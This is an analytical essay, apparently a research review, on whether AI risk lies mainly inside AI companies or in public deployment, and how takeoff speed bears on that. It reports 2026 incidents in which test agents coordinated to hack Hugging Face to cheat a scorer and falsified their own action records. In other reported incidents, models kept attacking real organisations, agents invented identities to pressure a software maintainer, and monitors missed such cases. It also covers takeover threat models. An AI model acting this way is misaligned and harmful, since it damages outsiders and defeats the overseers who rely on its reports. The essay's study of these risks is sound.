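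Suppose the leader is one year ahead of its rival when progress everywhere speeds up thirtyfold. Over the next year, the leader makes as much progress as it would have made in 30 years at the old pace. Public research that the rival can also use accounts for 27 of those years, and the leader's own research accounts for the other three. The rival's own research adds 2.4. The lead has grown from 1 year's worth of progress at the old pace to 1.6, but the rival can now make that much progress in about 20 days. To stay a full year ahead, the leader would need about 30 years' worth of ideas that nobody else had.

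The leader would do better if research sped up but leaks did not. Spies and departing employees still work at human speed, so a company might accumulate far more ideas before any of them leaked. Kokotajlo accepts that this makes a decisive advantage more likely than in earlier periods of rapid growth, but is unsure whether it outweighs the effect of shared progress.

Kokotajlo still thinks that a company would probably gain a decisive advantage if it did 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years. Christiano agreed that a major country could pull ahead of the others, but not that a company could. Kokotajlo answers that the company would not have to fight the US government, because it could gain control of the government through lobbying, activism and perhaps some dirty tricks. If he is right, the greatest danger in a slow takeoff could still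 come from the AI that one company uses internally, even after AI has spread through the economy.

### When the length of takeoff cancels out

The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein give a simple model in which the length of takeoff makes no difference to whether one AI defeats all others. In the model, two AI systems seek power. The one that starts first attacks as soon as it can, and the other tries to defend itself. The attack succeeds only if the defence isn't ready.

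Let T be the time each AI needs, once it exists, to get free of its developer's control and become able to attack or defend. Let L be the second AI's lag, A the time needed to prepare an attack and D the time needed to prepare a defence. The attack comes at T + A and the defence is ready at L + T + D. T cancels, so the first AI wins if A is less than L + D.

Suppose one AI needs 100 days to prepare an attack, and a second AI needs 50 days to prepare a defence but starts 40 days late. The defence is ready ten days before the attack, so both AIs survive. Now suppose both become ten times as fast at planning. The attack takes 10 days and the defence 5, but if the lag is still 40 days, the defence isn't ready until day 45 and the first AI wins. If the lag also shrinks tenfold, to 4 days, the defence is ready on day 9 and both survive again. In this example, faster planning helps the first AI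 only if its rival's lag doesn't shrink as much.

The cancellation holds only if both systems have the same T and every attack is certain to succeed or certain to fail. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein point out that the shape of takeoff would matter again if success depended on how much capability each side had built up. They tentatively think it is safer if several AIs survive, because some might share human values and people could ally with them. But people could also die in a war between the AIs, and in the Flash Economy scenario everyone dies without such a war.

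### Explosive growth that depends on factories

A full-stack explosion relies on industry in many countries, so much of the risk would lie outside AI companies even when growth was fastest. But that growth may later become concentrated in fewer countries.

Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) explains how a lead could grow. If AI and robots can do all work, a country can use its output to make more workers, and a larger economy may then grow faster than a smaller one. Suppose two groups of countries produce 60 and 40 units, don't trade with each other, and grow at rates proportional to their size, with the larger starting at 3.3% a year. After 20 years they produce 180 and 72. After 29 years they produce 1,800 and about 113, so the larger group's share has risen from 60% to 94%.

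Trade makes this harder for a single country. If all the other countries trade freely with each other, they grow like one large economy, so a country needs more than half of world output to outgrow them. The United States has about a quarter. Forethought thinks a lead in AI could plausibly raise that share above half, since Britain's share grew eightfold during the Industrial Revolution. A country that cut itself off from trade would also have to reinvent what it used to import, such as the chipmaking machines of the Dutch company ASML.

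The spread of technology is a bigger obstacle to one country outgrowing the rest. American AI companies would have good reason to sell their systems to foreign manufacturers, whose workers and factories could then build advanced robots. Forethought tentatively concludes that the leading country could outgrow the rest, but only with a concerted effort to stop its technology from spreading. The most likely route is for the United States and its allies to extend their export controls on AI chips so that they outgrow authoritarian countries. Power would then be concentrated in a group of countries, but their AI would be running factories and offices, not just research inside one company.

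An intelligence explosion is enough to give a company or country lasting dominance, but external deployment can also do so without one. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a RAND report, models two competing economies. The leader learns from how people use its AI and can spend the resulting income on more hardware. In some simulations the follower catches up, and in others even a modest lead becomes overwhelming.

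Speed matters more for how the follower can respond. Sytsma finds that the follower can delay or prevent dominance built through use and investment, especially if it acts early, but can do little about an intelligence explosion once it is established. The model leaves out misalignment, misuse and loss of control, so its results are evidence about who would gain economic power, not about whether people could control the AI.

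### An explosion of many minds

In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), all members of a research team at Google, argue that the picture of a single mind improving itself is almost certainly wrong. They think earlier leaps in intelligence came from new forms of social organisation, including language, writing, law and bureaucracy. A Sumerian scribe, for example, could keep grain accounts without understanding their role in the wider economy. They expect the next leap to involve billions of people working with even more AI agents, with intelligence "growing like a city".

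Part of their evidence comes from DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, two models that reason through problems before answering. In earlier work, Evans, Agüera y Arcas and other researchers found that these models simulate debates between different points of view without being trained to. The researchers tested the effect by encouraging such debates, and concluded that the debates explain why the models do better on hard problems.

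If intelligence is social in this way, designing good institutions for AI may be more useful than perfecting each system's goals. A court works because judges, lawyers and juries have defined roles, regardless of who fills them. Evans and colleagues suggest that government AI systems could similarly check private ones, for instance by auditing a company's hiring software for discrimination.

An intelligence explosion involving many minds could still happen inside one company. DeepSeek-R1's debates take place within a single model, and the 300,000 copies of Agent-4 in *AI 2027* form a large society in one company's data centres. The historical examples involve people with different experiences who could not copy one another's memories. If AI agents can specialise and share what they learn, a company may be able to create much of this variety internally. The argument points to external deployment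 only if outside people and organisations contribute something that the company's own agents can't.

Many AI systems may also share a fault. A post on the blog Astral Codex Ten describes a takeoff lasting three or four years, in which people hand much of the economy to millions of AIs and no single model can get far ahead. But only three to ten companies might be able to train the underlying models. Kokotajlo, who helped with the scenarios, suggests that if companies adapt these models to different jobs mainly by giving them instructions, the models' deepest values will probably still come from the original training. All copies of one company's model could then act as a single faction. If they took over, it would be in external deployment, but the best chance to stop them might have been during a training run inside the company.

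### Margin, copying and outside inputs

Whether the main risk lies in internal or external deployment depends on takeoff speed, but also on how far ahead the leading developer is, how easily others can copy its advances, and whether its progress depends on anything from outside.

The leader has to stay ahead long enough for its AI to do something decisive. A month might be plenty if the AI can disable its rivals within a week, but five years might be too short if the AI first has to build its own chip factories.

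Copying reduces this margin, and it can require very little information. According to Forethought, OpenAI made its reasoning model o1 much easier to reproduce just by announcing it with a graph showing that it performed better when it used more computing power to answer. But automation could make secrets easier to keep. A LessWrong commenter on *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* argues that once AI does all the research, no humans will know the important secrets or be able to leak them. The commenter also thinks it would be easy to stop the AI systems from leaking them, but this is doubtful if the systems are misaligned and have their own reasons to help a rival.

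A company that needs foreign chips, customers' data or new power stations can't keep its progress entirely private, and the people it depends on have a chance to notice what is happening and refuse to help. Suppliers have much less influence if the company already has enough chips to finish the work.

| Scenario | Leader's margin | Copying | Outside inputs | Main place of the risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
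| *AI 2027* | Two months, worth years of progress | Too slow to close the gap | Few before the point of no return | Internal deployment |
| Flash Economy | None at first | Immediate | Human companies, materials and land | External deployment |
| Soft takeoff, most ideas secret | About a year | Slow | Funding and chips | Internal deployment |
| Soft takeoff, most ideas public | Days or weeks | Fast | Public research, funding and chips | External deployment |
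| Full-stack explosion | Varies between countries | Fast unless governments block it | Factories, mines and suppliers in many countries | External deployment |

Takeoff speed is still some evidence of where the risk lies, because it affects all three assumptions. A takeoff that lasts only months probably depends mostly on software, so it needs few outside inputs. It also makes each month of the leader's head start more valuable and leaves less time for secrets to leak. But if rivals copy every major advance within days, there is little reason to expect one company to decide the outcome, even in a fast takeoff.

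## What the incidents of 2026 show about where failures begin

A company may need a long lead before its AI can decide everyone's future, but its AI can harm outsiders without any lead. In 2026, several developers found that agents they were testing had broken into outsiders' computers. No intelligence explosion was under way at the time. Lifland and colleagues estimate that even in November, AI had not yet doubled Anthropic's pace of progress. Internal systems can therefore be dangerous without a fast takeoff.

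Most of them happened during safety tests, which count as internal because the developers or their testers set the tasks.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July OpenAI tested several models on ExploitGym, a set of hacking problems. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each supposed to work alone. About 1,200 of them found an improvised message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there in five days. About 700 then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

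The agents were trying to cheat. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that its models had never solved 198 of the 898 problems, and that 93% of the problems discussed on the board were among these. Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the answers without solving the problems. But they expected the automatic scorer to check how they got them, so they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. The attack was pointless because OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check.

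One agent assigned work to hundreds of others, and some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. A few recognised that the attack was wrong and refused to help. But of the 533 agents active on the board as the attack grew, more than 90% quickly joined in.

This was a narrower kind of misalignment than the one in *AI 2027*. The investigators found agents using forbidden means to pursue a test score, but no plan to take over. The agents also looked for ways to falsify the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the transcripts contained small, successful trials of this. They did it to fool the scorer and rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people, but a system that wanted to deceive its developers could use the same skill.

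The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the intruder reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but that the company found no tampering with public models or datasets. OpenAI (2026) later disclosed that the agents had also used four accounts on four other services. The agents then turned to OpenAI's own networks, and by 19 July they had full administrator access to a research cluster, though customers' data and products were unaffected.

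Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did, and announced it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data, according to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. A security alert on 19 July led OpenAI to discover that its own agents were behind the attack, and it admitted responsibility on 21 July.

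There had been earlier signs. In late May, an OpenAI team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. In early July, the agents' activity caused an outage, but the leaders who handled it did not know how important the message board was. Staff rebuilt the affected service, and the tests resumed.

OpenAI already monitored the written reasoning of many models in training and of most internal coding agents, but not of the models in these tests. It says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. It found that adding ChatGPT's usual instructions and supporting software can make a model over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure in such tests.

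The difference in safeguards therefore seems to have mattered more than any gap in capability. The main model involved was an internal research model that OpenAI never meant to release, but it was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, which is now public. In a summary of the investigation, Greenblatt (2026) estimates that Sol accounted for roughly 5% of the activity, though this share depends partly on how many agents ran on each model.

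The outside investigation was narrow. The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and looked mostly at events between 7 and 13 July. OpenAI could redact non-public information, and the effectiveness of its safeguards was out of scope. The estimates of what better safeguards would have caught therefore come from OpenAI alone, and hindsight may have influenced them.

### Incidents at Anthropic and the AI Security Institute

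OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs, six of which had led to break-ins at three organisations. In each case Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and an outside testing company had left the connection open.

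Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target and accessed several hundred rows of production data. Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems, then used what it obtained to enter a security company's infrastructure. An internal research model broke into a third organisation's system but stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

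Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, but withdrew this judgement in September after a longer investigation. It found that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and had been reckless in pursuing their tasks. When researchers reran Mythos 5 from points in the original record and made it clearer that the targets were real, it usually continued, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. The research model may have stopped by luck, since it continued the attack in most reruns.

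The longer investigation also found a fourth incident, from January, which the first search had missed. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar problem in July while testing models from both companies. It had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cybersecurity filters. AISI's *Incident Report* says that in 10 of 122 runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent invented several identities to pressure a software maintainer into accepting malicious code, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but noted that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

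The organisations took very different lengths of time to notice what had happened:

| Tester | Unauthorised activity | When the tester noticed | What led to the discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Attack on Hugging Face, 10 to 13 July | 19 to 20 July | An alert about later activity inside OpenAI |
| Anthropic | Three incidents, the earliest in April | 24 July | A review prompted by OpenAI's disclosure |
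| Anthropic | A fourth incident, in January | August | Collecting transcripts for METR |
| AISI | 25 to 28 July | 28 July | An alert about data leaving a test system |

AISI contained its incident within about an hour of discovering it. Anthropic might have taken much longer to find its own incident if OpenAI had said nothing, because the two affected organisations Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed anything either.

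Anthropic discovered what Mythos 5 had done more than six weeks after it first released Fable 5, which has the same weights. Its checks before release had not found misalignment this severe. Anthropic says Fable 5's filters would have blocked the attacks and that such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use. Even so, a fault the company had missed internally had already reached the public, though with safeguards to contain it. This supports Kwon and Casper's point that internal deployment lies upstream of external deployment.

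Late discovery would be more dangerous in a fast takeoff. OpenAI learned of the breach about eight days after it happened. At its fastest pace, the company in *AI 2027* makes more than a year's worth of algorithmic progress in that time.

Afterwards, OpenAI paused some training of models intended for release, and its largest planned run was still on hold in late August. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic paused parts of its work but has resumed most of it under new safeguards.

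### Why the danger may not need an explosion

Pistillo and colleagues at Apollo Research argue that the risk of losing control of internal AI does not depend on an intelligence explosion. They are concerned about "handoff", in which a company delegates AI research to its agents, which review other agents' work and eventually decide what to build and release. Developers cannot yet guarantee that their agents are aligned, so a company might unknowingly hand part of its research to an agent that corrupts its successors, as Agent-4 does in *AI 2027*, or sabotages the tests meant to catch misaligned agents.

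None of these steps has to happen quickly. A misaligned agent could corrupt its successor whether the company builds that successor in two months or two years.

People already check very little of what internal agents do. OpenAI's figures imply that between 0.001% and 0.01% of its internal coding agents' sessions went to a person for review. At Anthropic, automated monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week, or one or two in every thousand, and people read about 50 of those. That implies a total of 50 million to 100 million transcripts a week, of which people read roughly one in every one to two million. This estimate covers only the internal platform that Anthropic's staff use most.

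A low share is acceptable if the monitors pick out the right cases, but monitors can make the same mistakes as the agents they watch. Anthropic tested its new offline monitors on its own incidents and found that they would have missed the one involving Mythos 5, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the targets as simulated. Pistillo and colleagues add that nobody has published a comparable test of the people who review the flags.

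Detecting a problem quickly doesn't guarantee a quick response either. In another incident at OpenAI, a monitor flagged an agent within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the case three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. If one incident produced 5,000 flags, reviewers who read 50 a week would need almost two years to clear them. A company could assign more people in an emergency, though perhaps not enough to keep up with thousands of agents.

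People may also approve what agents recommend without much thought. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which people chose the option their AI agent was secretly promoting 86% of the time. We can't tell from this figure alone how often they would have chosen that option without the agent, but it is a reason to doubt that people who approve a decision have always made it themselves.

METR reached a related conclusion before the July incidents. Its *Frontier Risk Report*, published in May 2026 and covering February and March, found that internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small "rogue deployments", in which agents run without the company's authorisation. A few unauthorised agents would fall far short of a takeover.

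In October METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models' misalignment posed a low risk of catastrophe. Its *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) tentatively agreed, but mainly because of the models' limited capabilities rather than Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. METR called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples left out of the public version led METR to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than public evidence suggested.

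If limited capability keeps the risk low, better models will gradually remove this protection even in a slow takeoff. An intelligence explosion could remove it within months, before the company had improved its safeguards. The incidents are therefore good evidence that internal failures can happen without an intelligence explosion, but weaker evidence that an internal catastrophe can. Chan and colleagues describe a possible worse version of the Hugging Face attack, in which more capable agents keep running on outside computers and form networks that are hard to contain.

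In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the investigators calls the attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get".

### Failures and misuse after release

The largest AI-related financial loss in these cases happened outside the AI companies. In late October, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, and the FBI blamed North Korea, according to The Record's *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (2026). Futurism's November report on Binance's own investigation describes months of preparation, including fake job interviews and the hijacking of an AI tool.

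The sum is well above the billion-dollar threshold in California's law, but it is hard to say how much of the loss to attribute to AI. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026), the security executive Ori Segal argues that only the hijacked tool was new and that the other steps needed no AI. The tool belonged to Binance, so the weakness came from a company that had adopted AI, not from attackers with a better model. This sort of risk should grow as AI spreads, at any speed of takeoff. Safeguards at an AI developer could have helped only by making the tool harder to hijack, whereas Binance could also have limited what the tool could do.

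Other people misuse public models deliberately. The Record's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026) describes two campaigns whose accounts OpenAI banned in October. The Russian operators ran a front research centre in Latin America, apparently staffed by local people who did not know its purpose, and used ChatGPT to create fake leaked documents. Some of their claims spread far enough for officials to deny them. The Iranian operators invented seven journalists and got nearly 100 articles published or republished in about a dozen outlets, but their AI-written comments on social media attracted little attention. Both campaigns combined ChatGPT with older methods, so we can't tell from their reach how much AI contributed.

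Released agents cheat too. The security company Gray Swan tested them in 25 scenarios and published the results in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (2026) in early December:

| Released model | Runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Cheating also led to the Hugging Face attack, so the underlying fault clearly persists after release. But cheating rates vary almost eightyfold, and two models from the same company have very different rates. This suggests developers can do a lot to reduce cheating before release. The results don't show how often the agents cheat on customers' ordinary tasks, or how much harm the cheating does.

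Safeguards on released models can also hinder defenders. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the July attack with commercial models, their filters blocked its requests because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. The company used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, instead. Wider access to AI helped the victim respond to a failure that began inside a developer.

### Comparing the two records

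Pistillo and colleagues write that the first real-world "bounded" losses of control, which people could still contain, all began in internal deployment and involved all the leading AI companies. Their evidence includes news reports about Google and Meta and further incidents at OpenAI. This supports the view that misaligned agents are now most dangerous inside the companies that build them. But the category excludes most deliberate misuse, so it cannot show that internal deployment accounts for most of the harm from AI. The AISI case also does not fit this view well, because the agents were running in a government institute's test environment, and better security at Anthropic would not have stopped them.

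Safety tests are also designed to find the limits of what a model can do. Testers remove filters, tell agents to hack, and give them very hard problems, some of which turn out to be impossible. Small changes in these conditions can make a big difference to the results. Anthropic's first review found break-ins in about one run in 23,500, while AISI recorded unsanctioned actions in one run in 12. These rates are not directly comparable, and neither is a sensible estimate of how often agents misbehave in everyday work.

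Public reports can miss both internal and external failures. Companies search their own records, decide what to publish and can revise their explanations, as Anthropic did. An internal incident that affects no outsider may never become public. Outside developers, OpenAI can find influence campaigns on its own service but not those that use downloaded models, and a firm whose AI tool makes a costly mistake may have good reason to keep quiet. Because so many people use AI, even rare external failures could add up to more harm than a few dramatic incidents inside developers.

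None of the incidents was the kind of catastrophe that matters most to this debate, a permanent loss of control of an AI system. Hugging Face contained the attack, and AISI stopped its agents. The incidents are evidence about how failures start and how long people take to notice them, but they cannot show which kind of failure is most likely to become irreversible.

Some of the evidence from inside OpenAI doesn't depend on tests designed to provoke hacking. The agents' first message board appeared in May during training, and OpenAI found that unauthorised communication and attempts to probe its systems became more common over a training run that contributed to the main model. According to Pistillo and colleagues, OpenAI's agents have also launched deployments with monitoring disabled. Such reports are more relevant to the fear that AI will corrupt its successors, because they concern the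 systems companies use to build and supervise AI.

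## Whether views on takeoff predict views on where risk lies

Two people can accept the same account of the Hugging Face attack and still disagree about how dangerous AI is. Ajeya Cotra argued that takeoff speed "underlies a huge range of disagreements" in the Planned Obsolescence post that proposed measuring takeoff in years of technology. A decade ago, debates about AI risk were often about when human-level AI would arrive. Many sceptics now expect it within ten years, but Cotra suspects they also expect it to take a very long time to transform the world after it arrives.

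Cotra gives three examples. If a six-month lead in AI becomes a centuries-long lead in weapons, the first country to develop human-level AI could probably impose its will on the others. If misaligned AI can easily create a deadly plague and survive without people, it could drive humanity extinct. And slowing AI down is worthwhile if it gives people a year or two to absorb the technology of 2100 before the technology of 2200 arrives. Someone who expects a slow takeoff will find all three less pressing.

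These examples are mostly about how much risk there is. Cotra doesn't say that takeoff speed explains where people think the risk lies, and offers no survey data about the sceptics.

*Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Morris and colleagues, FRI, 2024) supports the claim about the level of risk. In this 2023 project, 11 people worried about AI and 11 sceptics spent eight weeks trying to understand why they disagreed. At the end, the worried group still gave a median 20% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the sceptics gave 0.12%. Yet both groups thought it about 90% likely that AI would outperform humans at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100. The worried group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. Even if the sceptics expected such AI only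 at the end of this century, that leaves about 350 years before it replaces humans in that role.

### Which catastrophes researchers expected in 2020

In August 2020, for *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios* (2021), Clarke, Carlier and Schuett asked 135 researchers in AI safety and governance to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, and to say how likely each of five scenarios was to have been the cause. Of the 135 researchers, 75 replied.

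In the scenario called "Superintelligence", a single hostile AI quickly becomes able to dominate the world. Two scenarios came from Christiano's *What failure looks like*: AI that pursues easily measured goals, and many AIs that seek influence and then fail catastrophically. The other two were deliberate misuse and a war made worse by AI. The median answer was between 10% and 12.5% for each of the five, and 20% for "other scenarios".

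Respondents disagreed strongly, despite these similar medians. For every scenario, at least one respondent gave a probability of 70% or more, while 64% of respondents gave 10% or less to at least three scenarios. Most were also unsure of their answers. The median confidence was 2 on a scale from 0 (a random guess) to 6 (the certainty people have about fair dice).

If researchers had tended to hold either a fast and internal view or a slow and external one, those who favoured one of Christiano's scenarios should also have favoured the other and given "Superintelligence" a low probability. In a comment, Clarke reported only weak correlations between some scenarios. Some negative correlation is unavoidable, because the six probabilities should add up to 100%. If the answers to all six vary equally, their correlations average −0.2 even when respondents don't fall into groups with similar views.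 The weak correlations are therefore some evidence against a neat division into two camps, though they might have been stronger if Clarke and colleagues had not told people to skip any scenario they had thought about for less than an hour.

The survey also found that 69% of respondents had lowered their probability for "Superintelligence" since their first year in the field. Clarke and colleagues point out that respondents may just have come to think that a different catastrophe would happen first, so the drop doesn't necessarily show a shift towards expecting a slow takeoff. None of the scenarios specified whether the AI was in internal or external deployment, so the survey is only indirect evidence about where respondents think the risk lies.

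### What AI researchers said in interviews

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) invited 182 researchers and interviewed the 25 who agreed, in August and September 2025. Seven worked at frontier AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, three worked elsewhere in industry and two worked at nonprofits. The interviewers asked them to suppose that AI could significantly speed up AI research, then asked whether organisations would release such systems or keep them internal.

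Twenty people gave a clear answer. Ten expected companies to keep the systems internal, four expected public release, and six gave mixed answers, such as that it would vary by company. According to the paper's abstract, 17 of the 25 expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve such systems for internal use. Adding the mixed answers to the ten gives only 16, so it is unclear where the 17 comes from. The count of ten is easier to check, although it relies on Claude to classify the transcripts.

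The most common reason for expecting secrecy, which came up in 12 interviews, was that releasing a system would help competitors. Ten people mentioned scarce computing power. One estimated that $100,000 of computing might replace $1 million of researchers' salaries, which would make computing power more valuable for research than for serving customers. The main argument for release, that companies need revenue and investment, also came up in ten interviews. Seven people thought the government might intervene, and one of them expected the FBI to raid a company that kept such a system to itself.

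Company researchers mostly saw a clear path to automating AI research, whereas academics more often thought it would require conceptual breakthroughs. But one professor saw no obstacle to automating the work of a doctoral student, and one company researcher expected gradual change that people could observe. Another company researcher thought AI companies would have strong incentives to trade with the rest of the world, because the companies know so little about fields other than AI.

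The interviews suggest that takeoff speed doesn't determine whether risk lies mainly in internal or external deployment. Field and colleagues asked everyone to assume that AI could "significantly" accelerate research, and interviewees still disagreed about whether companies would release it. But "significantly" could mean anything from twice as fast to a hundred times as fast, so they may have been picturing very different takeoffs. Field and colleagues also didn't compare each person's view of takeoff speed with their answer about deployment.

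Researchers can also expect a system to stay internal without thinking that the main risk is internal. Twenty of the 25 researchers considered automated AI research one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. In 18 interviews, researchers worried that it would make other AI risks worse, and in 17 they worried that people would be unable to adapt quickly enough. Concentration of power came up in only six interviews, although the abstract lists it among the most frequent concerns. Many of these researchers therefore seem to fear that something that starts inside a company will overwhelm society outside it.

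One forecasting researcher reversed the usual inference and said that a lot of internal-only deployment of very advanced systems would be a sign of fast takeoff. Such deployment is weak evidence by itself, since Anthropic held back Mythos Preview in 2026 without any clear sign that AI had accelerated its research.

### Surveys that ask half of the question

No known survey records the same people's views on both takeoff speed and where the main risk lies. In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom asked experts how soon superintelligence would follow human-level AI, and the experts expected it in less than 30 years (*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, 2016). A takeoff that took most of that time would be slow on Bostrom's later scale.

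Newer surveys also omit either takeoff speed or where risk lies. METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025) describes a pilot survey of eight AI forecasting experts and ten "superforecasters", people with excellent records at prediction, about how much faster AI research might become and how this would affect society. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Internal Deployments* (2025) gives AI companies' answers to questions about safety testing before broad internal use, but these questions don't cover takeoff speed.

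The *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines*, from February 2026, asked when human-level AI would arrive, not how fast takeoff would be. The 59 respondents, all attending a summit on existential risk, gave a median 25% chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Those who expected human-level AI sooner tended to see more risk, but the correlation was only −0.25, so expected arrival dates account for about 6% of the variation in risk estimates. One commenter objected that the organisers had invited people from a cluster that represents perhaps 30% of thinking about AI safety. The correlation could be stronger in a more varied group.

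### Where prominent authors stand

Published arguments are more informative because many authors discuss both takeoff speed and risk. The table shows how closely some of their positions match the pattern of linking fast takeoff to risk from internal deployment and slow takeoff to risk from external deployment.

| Who | View of speed | Main concern | Fits the pairing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky | Abrupt, with little economic warning | One misaligned AI kills everyone | Yes |
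| Kokotajlo and Lifland | A superhuman AI researcher in 2027, then very fast progress | Misaligned AI corrupts its successors inside a company | Yes |
| Davidson | Uncertain, from months to over a decade | Misaligned AI or a small group seizes power | Partly |
| Chan and colleagues | An intelligence explosion is possible | Loss of control, weaker checks on power, and a society that can't adapt in time | Partly |
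| Evans and colleagues | An explosion involving many minds | Good institutions for AI throughout society | No |
| Critch | One fast story and one slow one | Automated companies push people aside in both | No |
| Pistillo and colleagues | The danger doesn't require an explosion | A company hands its research to misaligned agents | No |
| Christiano, 2018–2019 | Slow, but much faster than today's growth | AI throughout the economy pursues the wrong goals | Yes |
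| Kulveit and colleagues | Gradual | People lose influence over the economy, culture and the state | Yes |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Adoption takes decades | Misuse, inequality and surveillance | Yes |
| Reed | Slow, because AI needs practice in real jobs | Policy may focus too much on internal deployment | Yes |

Six of the eleven rows fit, two fit partly and three don't. They aren't a representative sample, and they aren't fully independent, since Davidson is one of Chan's co-authors. All four who expect slow progress or slow adoption are mainly concerned with what happens outside AI companies, while those who think a fast takeoff is possible are divided.

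Chan and colleagues argue that faster AI progress can increase the danger outside the company developing it. AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, whereas people have to manufacture a vaccine, distribute it and give it to each patient. The faster AI improves, the more the threat could outpace the response. In cybersecurity, by contrast, attack and defence could both speed up. Their argument applies only if the dangerous capability gets out of the company, through release, theft or an employee's misuse.

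Davidson's forecast is hard to classify because it covers both fast and slow takeoffs. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (2023), Davidson gave a 25% chance that AI would take less than a year to go from being able to do 20% of the world's cognitive tasks to being able to do all of them, and a 20% chance that it would take more than ten years. Davidson described these estimates as not robust.

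Even when an author's views fit the pairing, their view on takeoff speed may not be the reason for their view on where risk lies. Kokotajlo, for example, thinks one company could win even a slow takeoff, so a slower forecast might not change his main concern.

People's views about secrecy can also depend on facts that have little to do with takeoff. In Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*, written soon after GPT-5 launched, Davidson suggested that companies might start keeping their best models private once those models did most of the research. Ege Erdil, who doubts that automated research alone would bring enormous progress, said companies were not holding back better models: "The reason they don't release it is that they don't have it." Anthropic's Model 2 was a later exception, but Erdil could accept this without expecting a faster takeoff.

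### Other explanations for the disagreement

A person's employer may influence both views. Company researchers told Field and colleagues that they discuss recursive improvement at work and have seen how quickly AI advances. One doctoral student said that people in academia who raise the subject risk being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Sceptics replied that companies have reason to exaggerate to investors. People who already believe in rapid progress are also more likely to join these companies, so their beliefs could also influence where they work.

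Field's earlier survey of 111 AI experts, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), suggests that what people study may matter more than whether they work in industry. Academics and industry professionals both leaned slightly towards agreeing that people overstate catastrophic AI risks, averaging 3.27 and 3.57 out of 5, while safety researchers averaged 1.57. However, the survey included only ten safety researchers, most of them from a single fellowship.

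National security specialists focus on misuse by adversaries, which 72% of those surveyed in 2026 ranked among the top three AI threats to US security, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *AI and the Future of National Security*. Their job is to watch adversaries, so one would expect this answer whatever they think about takeoff. But in the institute's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*, over half also put the risk of catastrophic loss of control at or above the level they consider acceptable.

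Views about alignment probably matter too. Field found that experts tended to see AI either as a tool people can control or as an agent they can't. Someone in the first group, who thinks people can always turn off a misbehaving system, has little reason to fear a hidden goal like Agent-4's, even in a fast takeoff. The remaining dangers would be that people misuse AI or gain too much power through it, which can happen inside or outside a company. Believing that alignment is easy therefore affects which harms seem likely more than where they seem likely to begin.

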